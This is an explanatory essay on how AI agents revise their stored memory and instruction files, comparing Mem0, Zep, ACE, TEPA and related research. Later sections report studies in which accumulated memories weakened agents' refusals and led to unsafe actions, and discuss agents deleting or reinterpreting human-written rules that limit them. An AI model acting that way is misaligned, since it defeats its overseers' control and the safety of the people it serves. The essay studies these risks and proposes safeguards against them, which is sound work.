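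A perfectly consistent judge may still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always chose the first option would agree with itself every time. A judge that always preferred the newest memory entry would be just as consistent, even when that entry was a mistake.

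## Appending, rewriting, deleting and superseding compared

Suppose a developer cuts the full test run from 40 minutes to eight, and the agent in the example project learns of it. The agent can handle E3 in several ways, which differ in what happens to the old line:

- **Appending** adds "The full suite takes eight minutes" and leaves E3 as it is.
- **In-place rewrite** changes "40" to "eight", and the old figure is lost.
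- **Deletion** removes E3. The agent has to add the new figure separately.
- **Supersession** adds the new figure and marks E3 as replaced. The agent stops relying on E3 but can still read it as history.
- **Full rewrite** has a model write the whole file again with the new figure in it, so any line may change.

In belief revision theory, appending is expansion and deletion is contraction. In-place rewriting and supersession are two ways to carry out a revision. Narrowing a rule to allow an exception is usually an in-place rewrite. The table scores each operator on its own, assuming no backups.

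| Operator | Accepts the new information | Consistent afterwards | Minimal change | Old text recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | Yes | No, if an old entry conflicts | Yes, nothing is lost | Yes |
| In-place rewrite | Yes | Yes, if the agent finds every conflicting entry | Depends on the model's wording | No |
| Delete | Not by itself | Yes, if the agent finds every conflicting entry | Yes, with one claim per entry | No |
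| Supersede | Yes | Yes among current entries, if the agent finds every conflict | Yes, with one claim per entry | Yes |
| Full rewrite | Usually | Not guaranteed | No | No |

Supersession scores best, but it works only if the conflict is found, and the store keeps growing. None of the operators updates E7, the daily commit limit that depends on E3, unless someone has recorded the link between the two.

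### Mem0's change from four operations to one

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described a memory service that lets a language model choose the operator. Mem0 extracted facts from each exchange, looked up the ten most similar memories for each fact, and had GPT-4o-mini choose one of four operations:

- **ADD** creates a memory when no equivalent one exists.
- **UPDATE** adds complementary information to an existing memory.
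- **DELETE** removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- **NOOP** changes nothing.

A second version, which stored memories as a graph, marked outdated relationships as invalid instead of removing them.

Mem0 has since stopped updating and deleting memories during extraction. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key information, and deletion sometimes removed facts that became relevant later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store now keeps both facts, and the search is supposed to rank the current one higher. Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for customers moving to the new version, warns that the number of memories will keep growing and suggests expiry dates or periodic cleanup for anyone with a limit.

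After the change, Mem0's score on questions about updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations. But the company also rebuilt the search and began storing facts that the agent had stated, so the gain can't be credited to appending alone. On BEAM, which uses much longer histories, the new version scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens, its lowest score in any of the ten categories, and 32.5 at ten million. Mem0 published no BEAM scores for the old version, so it's unclear whether contradictions became harder or easier to handle.

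A system that only appends to its memory doesn't choose between two conflicting facts until someone asks a question. Some systems delay the choice deliberately. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of APEX-MEM, which never removes anything from storage and resolves changes at query time.

### Zep's validity periods

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a memory service that makes the choice earlier, when new information arrives. In an example from Zep's *Facts*, a customer named Kendra loves Adidas shoes until hers break, then says she prefers Puma. Zep tries to mark the old preference as no longer valid and adds two facts, that her Adidas shoes broke and that she likes Puma shoes.

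Each fact has four dates. Suppose the test suite became faster on 1 June and the agent heard about it on 3 June. E3 would then have these:

| Date | Meaning | For E3 |
|---|---|---|
| Created | When Zep stored the fact | 10 March |
| Valid from | When the fact became true | 10 March |
| Invalid from | When the fact stopped being true | 1 June |
| Expired | When Zep marked it as invalid | 3 June |

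With both timelines, a developer can see that the agent still planned for a 40-minute run on 2 June because it had no way to know the figure was already wrong. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls this bi-temporal modelling and notes that it preserves a faithful history because nothing overwrites the old fact.

The history is accurate only if its dates are, and Zep infers those dates from the text. Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates* announced corrections to two kinds of mistake: Zep had given some plans and promises future dates, and it had marked some facts as invalid because of soft deadlines. A remark such as "we hope to finish the migration by Friday" could have led Zep to mark a fact as invalid when it was still true on Saturday. Zep also warns developers that the dates don't establish that a fact was ever true.

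### Full rewrites and itemised additions

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) introduced a memory of strategies and code snippets that a model maintains as it works. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the model rewrites the entire memory after each task. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model shortened the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no memory.

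That was a single run, and full rewriting still helped on average. Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the mean AppWorld score from 42.4% to 51.9%. But one careless rewrite can erase everything the memory has gained, and an agent can't undo it without a backup.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed ACE to prevent such losses. A model attempts a task, extracts lessons from the attempt and writes them as short, separate entries. Ordinary code then adds these entries to the memory, so the model never has to reproduce the old ones. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful and how often harmful. A further step compares the entries' embeddings and removes near-duplicates. ACE's mean score on AppWorld was 59.5%.

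ACE may prune less than its design suggests. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released code only appends new entries and doesn't prune or merge them effectively. The researchers had to cap the memory at 100 entries so it wouldn't take up too much of the context window.

Storing lessons as itemised entries also doesn't make them correct. On FiNER, a test of labelling financial documents, accuracy without memory was 70.7%. ACE raised it to 76.7% when the model could check its work against the right answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it couldn't. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 74.2% with the right answers and 68.3% without them. Any operator that accepts new text can damage an agent's memory if the agent writes down lessons without reliable feedback.

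### TOKI's rules for choosing a winner

An agent that supersedes entries has to choose which of two conflicting facts takes precedence. TOKI, Wang's database design, has four rules for this choice. The table applies them to the conflict between penicillin and amoxicillin in Alice's medication record.

| Rule | Result for Alice | A use in a software project |
|---|---|---|
| The latest entry wins | Amoxicillin | A new timing of the test suite |
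| The best-supported entry wins | Whichever has the higher confidence score | Two timings that disagree |
| Someone decides | The system waits for a clinician | The testing rule against the ten-minute limit |
| A fixed policy decides | The hospital's drug list settles it | A project rule against a personal preference |

Whichever rule applies, TOKI writes the losing fact to an audit record, which ordinary searches skip but an investigator can read.

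If a language model acts as the judge, TOKI also logs its verdict under the prompt, the model version, the settings and the facts that the judge read. When the same question comes up again, the system reads the logged verdict instead of calling the judge.

The log matters because a judge can give different answers when asked the same question twice. If it chooses amoxicillin with probability *p*, two independent calls disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9. A system that recovers from a crash by repeating its earlier steps could end up with a different medication on record. Wang proves that, under the model's assumptions, no system with an inconsistent judge can rule this out unless it keeps such a log or something equivalent. None of the deployed systems that Wang audited kept either.

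A log makes a verdict repeatable whether or not it is right. It also gives no protection when the developer switches to a new model, because the new model needs a new log entry. Wang's comparison with other memory systems was too small to show that TOKI gives better answers, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

### BeliefMem's competing conclusions

All the systems described so far treat each stored conclusion as true until something replaces it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can keep an agent from correcting a mistake. Suppose calls to an online service time out several times and the agent writes "The service has failed". It then avoids the service and never finds out that the problem was a temporary limit on requests.

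Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions side by side, each with a probability, and shows them all to the agent. When new evidence supports a conclusion with current probability *p*, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

where *d* is the strength of the evidence as estimated by a language model. The result can't exceed 0.99. If "The service has failed" starts at 0.7 and another timeout has strength 0.7, the probability rises to 0.91. When evidence supports a rival conclusion, BeliefMem lowers the old one to 0.25 and archives its previous value.

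These numbers aren't true probabilities, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, and the values for rival conclusions need not add up to one. The formula also treats every observation as independent. Four timeouts of strength 0.7 during one brief outage are enough to reach the 0.99 limit, though they may all have the same cause. Expert systems that added up evidence had the same weakness when a rule appeared twice. One successful call cuts the conclusion from 0.99 to 0.25, so the latest evidence still has a strong influence.

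Even so, BeliefMem succeeded on 59.9% of household tasks in a text-based simulation using half of the available past experience, compared with 54.0% for the best competing system. Hiding the probabilities from the agent lowered success to 51.8%. When the researchers planted false conclusions in memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single conclusions.

The approach suits uncertain facts and guesses about a user's preferences, but not E4. A probability of 0.6 on a ten-minute limit could mean that the agent isn't sure the lead set it, but not that the agent should obey it 60% of the time.

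### Lessons that get worse with each update

In *memory consolidation*, a language model rewrites many past episodes into fewer general lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent does this repeatedly, mainly using ARC-AGI puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

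The researchers began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then went through the same puzzles, with correct solutions supplied, and updated its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles (52.6%) with these lessons in its context window. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved at least 18. The gap was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times: the model solved an average of 55.8% with step-by-step updates and 70.0% with a single pass.

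The fall from 100% overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that had already been solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail on a second try. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a better estimate. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% with lessons from one round and 38.5% with lessons from ten. It solved every puzzle at least once without memory, but never solved 13 of them with the ten-round lessons. Ten rounds of lessons therefore lowered the solve rate, but by closer to 20 percentage points than 47.

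### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the effects of different operators, Zhang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 learn from 400 puzzles one at a time and then tested it on 50 new ones of the same kinds.

| What the agent stored | What it could do to old entries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 38.6% |
| Lessons | Rewrite them in place | 43.2% |
| Lessons | Read them but not change them | 50.0% |
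| Lessons | Read and delete them but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Lessons | Neither read nor change them when adding new ones | 70.0% |
| Raw records of solved puzzles | Keep them as they were | 76.6% |

Memory worked better the closer it was to the raw records. These figures don't clearly support the researchers' claim that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding it gained 6.8 points, no more than the rewriting version typically varies between runs. Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones gained another 20 points. A likely reason is that the model repeats flaws from the lessons it reads when it writes new ones. This resembles the cycle of repeated errors that agents can avoid by discarding lessons after use.

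Hiding old entries is impractical, however, because a model can't avoid repeating entries it can't see. When the agent processed eight puzzles at a time, the version that hid old entries accumulated almost five times as many as the version that showed them, and eventually overran the context window. Even before the overrun, it was no more accurate.

Allowing deletion raised accuracy over plain appending by 14 percentage points with one puzzle at a time and by 10 with eight. The three middle rows of lessons have no error margins, and each puzzle counts for two points, so the order of 64% and 70% means little. The advantage of deleting over rewording is more convincing because it appeared at both batch sizes.

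Making fewer, larger updates also helped. Accuracy with in-place rewriting was 59.0% when the agent consolidated 32 puzzles at a time. The model was better at telling which examples belonged together when it saw more of them at once.

### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues identified three kinds of error. The model combined puzzles that needed different solutions, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to the few examples it had seen. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, an agent that kept merging lessons across tasks accumulated overgeneralised entries about five times as fast as one that wrote separate lessons for each task.

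A single bad entry can affect many tasks. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying the product. Removing that procedure raised the success rate.

Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the length of the memory explains little of the loss. In one test, rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, mainly by telling the model to treat its stored strategies as tentative hints and to ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

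On household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91.1% of the time with raw records, 75.3% with ACE and 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with ACE than with any selection of raw records. Raw records also grow without limit, and an agent facing a new kind of task may need a general lesson more than old cases.

### Agents that managed their own memory

A more capable agent might avoid these errors if it could decide what to keep. The researchers let a coding agent freely inspect, revise and delete its memory, and ran it with four recent models at their highest reasoning settings. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

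| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Each model's best score is the highest of several measurements, so luck probably inflates it, and GPT-5.5's best was only one puzzle above its starting score. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer. Two models ended ten points lower than they started, one ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points higher. On 50 puzzles, differences of this size could partly be chance, but 400 steps of experience clearly helped much less than one would expect from the early gains.

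In a separate experiment, agents could keep a raw record, delete an entry or consolidate several records into a lesson. They mostly kept raw records, and they did about as well when the researchers removed the option to consolidate. Forcing them to consolidate at every step generally made them perform worse. The harm therefore seems to come more from having to write general lessons all the time and throw away the evidence than from writing such lessons at all.

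### When the facts change

In those puzzles, a correct solution stays correct. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the correct choice changes. A simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each kind of task. The right tool stayed the same for a while and then changed without notice, and the agent learned only whether its choice had worked. A second version of the test used real files, and a third used changes in a user's preferences. The table shows success after the change.

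| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every entry active | 21.0% | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% | 83.7% |
| Retire contradicted entries (TEPA) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% |

An agent that only appended to its memory performed well until the tool it had learned to use stopped working. It then did worse than an agent with no memory, because it kept retrieving the old tool.

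TEPA files each entry under a key, such as the type of task and input, and counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts it. With *s* supporting and *f* contradicting observations, it estimates the chance that the entry is valid as

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

and retires the entry if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own, this rule would protect old entries far too well. An entry with 20 successes would need 49 failures before TEPA retired it. A second rule therefore looks only at recent results and retires an entry that has mostly failed lately. Retired entries go to an archive, and the agent can start using one again if new evidence supports it.

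Removing the retirement step lowered success on the simulated tools from 95.0% to 21.1%, so the whole advantage comes from that step. The cruder remedy of clearing the entire memory after a failure achieved 79.6%.

Letting the latest entry win also failed here, scoring 21.0%, the same as appending. That rule did very well on the FactConsolidation questions discussed earlier, where a new statement supplies the new value. On a short version of that test, it scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA, against 58.3% for appending. In the tool test, the agent saw only that the old tool had failed. Because the latest-entry rule stored only successes, it had nothing newer to put in the old entry's place. An agent therefore needs a way to withdraw an entry before it knows what should replace it, which is contraction rather than revision.

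The tool and preference tests used fixed programs in place of a language model, and every observation came with a reliable key. A language model might notice that a tool no longer works and try another, so appending could do less harm in practice. TEPA also did no better than no memory across the whole preference test, which suggests that memory was of little use in those tasks.

### Why appending wins one test and loses the other

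Zhou and colleagues give a condition that accounts for both results. If an agent retrieves an outdated entry with probability *x* and then follows it with probability *y*, memory does more harm than good when *xy* is greater than the benefit from the entries that are still correct. For example, an agent that retrieves the outdated entry 60% of the time and follows it half of those times loses 30 points, which the correct entries would have to make up.

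Appending preserves evidence well but is a poor way to decide which evidence still applies. In the ARC-AGI tests, raw records never became outdated, so *x* was zero and each added record could only help or be irrelevant. In the tool test, the outdated entry best matched the task after the change, so *x* and *y* were both high.

The two studies are therefore compatible, since both favour keeping old text intact. TEPA archives what it retires, and the puzzle agents did best with their original records. Supersession preserves the old text and also keeps outdated entries out of the agent's answers. PACMI, described earlier, also keeps replaced entries for questions about the past. But neither TEPA nor the puzzle study tested supersession on lessons written by a language model, where the system would first have to recognise that two differently worded lessons conflict.

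### What this means for instructions

The puzzle results are a reason to save a person's exact wording of an instruction, which is the closest thing to a raw record, and not only a model's summary of it. A summary could easily turn E6, "Skip the tests when only documentation changed", into "Skip unnecessary tests", which loses the condition that made it safe. An agent can relearn a lost lesson about a puzzle by trying again, but it can't find out what the team's lead wanted that way. The results also support editing single lines instead of rewriting the file, and occasionally reviewing many entries instead of updating after every session. All of this is an inference from lessons about puzzles, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues didn't test instruction files.

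TEPA's result applies directly to facts such as E3, which should be retired when there is a new timing. It also applies to an instruction when a newer one fills the same slot, as when "Use pnpm" replaces "Use npm". But a newer instruction in the same slot doesn't always replace the older one. E1 and E6 both concern tests before a commit, and a program that kept only the newer one would turn an exception into the whole rule.

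Counting successes and failures doesn't work for instructions. The agent can follow E5 and use print() for years without failure, so TEPA would record growing support for an entry whose reason disappeared when someone repaired the logger. If the agent often misses the ten-minute limit in E4, those failures aren't evidence that the lead has dropped the limit. The signal to retire an instruction has to be a newer instruction or the loss of its recorded reason.

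How an agent supersedes an instruction also depends on how the file loads. A database search can skip entries marked as replaced, but a line marked "superseded" in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md still enters the context window in every session, and the model may follow it anyway. The agent therefore has to remove the old line from the file. If the file is under version control, deleting the line is enough, because the history preserves the old text and the commit message can give the reason. Otherwise, the agent can move the line to an archive file that doesn't load automatically.

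## Who may add and remove entries

Suppose the agent in the example project reads the contributor guide of a library the project uses. The library's maintainers don't insist on tests, so the agent writes "Tests are optional" in its own memory file. If this line means the agent doesn't have to run tests before a commit, it contradicts E1 and E2. The success postulate for revision requires the agent to accept new information, so the agent would keep the new line and delete both testing rules.

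### For and against accepting everything

The postulate is sensible because it separates deciding whether to believe something from adjusting the other beliefs, and AGM theory deals only with the adjusting. It also lets an agent correct its notes when new information contradicts them, which often happens because the notes are wrong. An agent that rejected everything that contradicted its notes could never replace an outdated figure such as E3.

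The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that a person may find some statements too implausible ever to believe. Agents have more ordinary reasons to refuse an entry. The agent may have misread a page, as it did with the library's guide, copied another agent's mistake, or drawn a faulty conclusion. Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* points out that a mistaken conclusion can outlast the material behind it, so a later session may see only the conclusion. In a store shared by several people, an entry can also be right for the person who supplied it and wrong for everyone else.

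### Refusing an entry or accepting part of it

In *non-prioritised* belief change, new information doesn't automatically take priority over old information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions, including David Makinson's screened revision (1997) and credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues studied in 2001.

| Operation | What the agent does | Result for "Tests are optional" |
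|---|---|---|
| Semi-revision | Adds the statement, then restores consistency by giving up either it or old entries | Depends on which side ranks higher |
| Screened revision | Refuses a statement that contradicts a protected core, and otherwise revises without touching the core | Refused if E1 is in the core |
| Credibility-limited revision | Revises only by statements from a set of credible ones | Refused unless the set includes it |
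| Selective revision | Accepts only part of what the statement implies | Might become "Tests are optional when only documentation changed" |

Semi-revision still needs a good ranking of entries. If newer entries rank higher, the agent accepts the new line. If the agent makes as few deletions as possible, it rejects the line, but only because the file contains the testing rule twice.

Selective revision gains nothing here, since E6 already exempts documentation. The agent actually learned that the library's guide treats tests as optional, and this is the accurate entry to store. It isn't logically part of the statement "Tests are optional", because it doesn't follow from it.

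Screened revision can force an agent to delete a true entry. Suppose the file contains E1 and E3, only E1 is in the core, and someone proposes the ten-minute limit in E4. The limit doesn't contradict E1 by itself, so the agent accepts it. The three entries now conflict, but the agent isn't allowed to remove E1 or refuse E4, so it has to delete E3, which is true. To avoid this, the agent should check each new instruction against the core and its verified facts together.

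In its standard form, credibility-limited revision accepts or rejects a sentence without considering its source. It would treat "Tests are optional" the same way whether it came from the team lead or a web page, so a memory system has to evaluate each statement together with its source.

Protection against new entries also fails if the agent can delete freely. It could remove E1 and then add "Tests are optional", since nothing would contradict it any more. *Shielded contraction* prevents the removal by letting the agent withdraw only statements that belong to a set of retractable ones. A request to withdraw any other statement leaves the memory unchanged.

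### Ranking the sources

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to rank instructions. The October 2025 version, since revised, has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root rules that nobody can override, system rules from OpenAI, instructions from developers, instructions from users, and guidelines that context can override. Within a level, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one. The model's own messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it.

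A note that a model wrote to itself should therefore have no authority of its own. But an instruction's level of authority depends on the type of message that contains it, and the application chooses that type. If the application places the agent's note in a user message as ordinary text, the note gains the user's authority. This is a risk wherever agents can write to instruction files. An agent could write "Tests are optional" in one and later obey it as if a person had written it.

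Claude Code keeps people's instructions and Claude's own notes in separate files, but according to Anthropic the model treats both as context, not as enforced settings. An organisation can install its own CLAUDE.md, which loads before the others and which individual developers can't exclude. Anthropic recommends using this file for guidance and enforcing rules through managed settings, which the program applies regardless of what the model does.

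Authority to give instructions is different from reliability about facts:

| Source | May it set a rule? | How reliable is it on facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Yes, for all its projects | Reliable on its own policies, but perhaps out of date on a project's details |
| User | Yes, within the organisation's rules | Usually reliable on their own wishes, less so on measurements |
| Agent | No, but it may propose one | Better when it measured something than when it inferred it |
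| Outside text | No | May be the best source on its own subject |

The library's guide is a good source on how the library accepts contributions and has no say over this project's tests.

To apply such a ranking, the store has to record where each entry came from. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a record of each entry's writer (a user, an agent, a tool or an outside source), its trust level (one of four) and the entries it was derived from. Two of the levels separate trusted from untrusted derived entries, so an agent's summary of a web page need not gain trust just because the agent wrote it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed record that also names the session, so that people could quarantine everything an agent wrote during a compromised session.

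*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) instead gives each writing agent a trust score that changes with its behaviour. In one test, an agent wrote normally for a while and then began to add contradictory content, and its score fell by 72%. However, an agent could also lose trust for a correct update, because the first agent to report that the test suite now takes four minutes also contradicts the store.

### Labelling an entry's origin

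Software can also show the model where an entry came from and let the model decide how much to rely on it. *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a conference talk abstract by Argha, describes warning the model that another agent wrote the stored context and that the context may be stale. In controlled testing, the warning reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

The abstract doesn't name the models, describe the test or give the number of trials, so the figures are hard to generalise. The warning covered both origin and age, and either message could have caused the drop. Even on these figures, the contamination still got through a third of the time, and Argha acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unsolved. Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* calls the result a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary". That seems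 right, because labels are easy enough to use everywhere but shouldn't be the only protection for a production database against outside pages.

### When harmless memories weaken refusals

Entries can make an agent less safe even if nobody planted them and each one is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents complete ordinary web and household tasks and store lessons from them. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share on which the agent behaved unsafely. With a fixed memory, the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

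A longer prompt alone might have caused this, so the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows attack success on BrowserART, a test of harmful browser tasks, for agents that updated their memory as they worked.

| Model | No memory | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
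| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore explains most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that most of the memories described how to carry out a task, which encouraged the agent to act. Retrieving more of them made the agent less safe.

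They also let agents remember refusing harmful requests. This largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised its strategies. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent that its memories were for reference only, and that it must decide independently, raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered attack success to 13.1%. The experiment had no control for prompt length.

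In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past experience rewarded a bad shortcut. In one case, an agent whose memory favoured reassuring patients advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models chose unsafe actions in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none without the memories. The researchers designed these memories to mislead, so the figure measures how easily models follow such memories, not how often they arise. One arose during a simulation of 100 customer service conversations. The agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which its safety collapsed within ten rounds.

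*MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that attacks succeeded substantially less often without the accumulated memory. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. Still, a filter that checked entries one at a time for harmful content would have let through all the memories in the experiments on harmless tasks.

### Deleting a rule that a person wrote

One argument for letting agents delete rules that people wrote is that an agent may be the first to notice that a rule no longer fits. People often leave old instructions in place for years, and if the agent has to ask before each deletion, many stale entries will stay.

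But the agent sees only part of the evidence. Every transcript shows the 40 minutes lost by following E1, while the accidents that a successful prohibition prevents leave no record. The rule may also have a reason that nobody wrote down. And if experience makes agents more inclined to act, as Zhao's results suggest, an agent with a long memory may be a poor judge of the rules that restrict it.

An entry that limits the agent's own behaviour needs even more protection. People can't rely on a limit that the agent can remove, even if the agent usually has good reasons for removing it. OpenAI applies a similar principle to interpretation, saying that its models shouldn't let lower-ranking content, including their own earlier messages, influence how they read higher-ranking principles. Likewise, a line in the agent's own notes saying "Tests are optional" shouldn't lead it to read E1 more loosely.

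Who may delete an entry should depend on whose authority it carries, because who typed it is not a reliable test. Suppose a user complains about a deleted branch, and the agent writes "Ask before deleting branches". The rule carries the user's authority even though the agent wrote it, so the agent shouldn't be free to delete it later. The agent can freely correct its own factual notes, such as a timing it measured. For a rule that came from a person, it should propose the deletion, give its reason and leave the decision to someone with the authority to change the rule. If that person asks for the deletion, the agent should simply carry it out.

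Adding a restriction is usually less dangerous than removing one, but a file full of self-imposed limits could make an agent less useful, as happened with agents that remembered their refusals.

### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Any recorded change, after the fact | Harm done before anyone looks | Little work, but deleted text remains |
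| Review of proposed changes | Visible mistakes and misattributed rules | Combined effects of harmless entries | A reviewer's time for every change |
| Trial runs | Changes in behaviour, including combined effects | Situations outside the test tasks | Many runs of the agent |
| Limits on mass deletion | A careless rewrite of the whole file | Slow losses, or one vital line | Delays to useful cleanups |
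| Protected entries | Removal of the listed rules | New entries that work around them | Someone must keep the list current |
| A person in the deletion path | Loss of rules whose reasons the agent doesn't know | Anything the person approves unread | Interruptions, and stale entries that stay longer |

**Version history** takes the least effort and should come first, because it makes most other mistakes reversible. An ordinary history may not be enough if an attacker can edit it too. *ContextNest* (2026) computes a code from each version's content, author, date and position, and links it to the codes of earlier versions, so altering or backdating an old version breaks the chain. This doesn't stop someone who impersonates an authorised writer, and it can't show whether an entry was right when it was written. Version history also keeps text that a user has asked the agent to forget, so the system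 needs a separate way to erase personal data.

**Trial runs** are the only safeguard in the table that could have directly revealed the effect Zhao's team measured, and only if they included requests the agent should refuse. Detecting a small change in compliance takes hundreds of runs with each version of the file.

**Limits on mass deletion** would have stopped the single rewrite that erased nearly all of an agent's memory in the AppWorld test. But a limit of three deletions per session would still let an agent empty a 39-line file in 13 sessions, and it would block the wholesale rewrites that account for most removals in real projects. Exceeding the limit should therefore trigger a review rather than a refusal.

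Protected entries need a check that covers every way of editing the file. If the agent may rewrite the whole file, the software has to compare the old and new versions and restore any protected line that is missing. When the agent removes duplicates, it should delete the unprotected copy.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

A wholesale rewrite can change dozens of entries at once. Few people would weigh every change carefully, and some may approve the whole list unread. In the design that *PerMIT* (2026) describes, an untrusted entry becomes trusted only after the software displays its exact text and a reviewer, who may be another model, confirms it. *PerMIT* acknowledges that this safeguard depends entirely on the reviewer's decision.

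The best solution is to ask a person about fewer changes. Suppose the agent wants to correct E3 after a new timing, delete E2 as a copy of E1, delete E5 because the logger works, and delete E7 because E3 has changed. It can verify the timing itself, and deleting E2 loses nothing if E1 is protected. Only the deletions of E5 and E7 need a person's decision. The software can show each one separately, with the old line, the reason for the change and the source of that reason.

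If nobody responds to a proposed change, the old entry should stay and the proposed one should have no effect. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) separates accepted entries from uncommitted, speculative and rejected ones, which would prevent a pending entry from influencing the agent before it is approved. A team can also check its reviewers by occasionally proposing a deletion they should refuse.

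Reviewers will still approve some changes carelessly. Version history can restore a deleted rule, but only if someone notices that it is missing. The few most important rules should therefore be enforced outside the memory file. For example, a hook can run the test suite before every commit that changes code. If the agent has no permission to edit or bypass the hook, the tests will run even if "Tests are optional" stays in the memory file for months.
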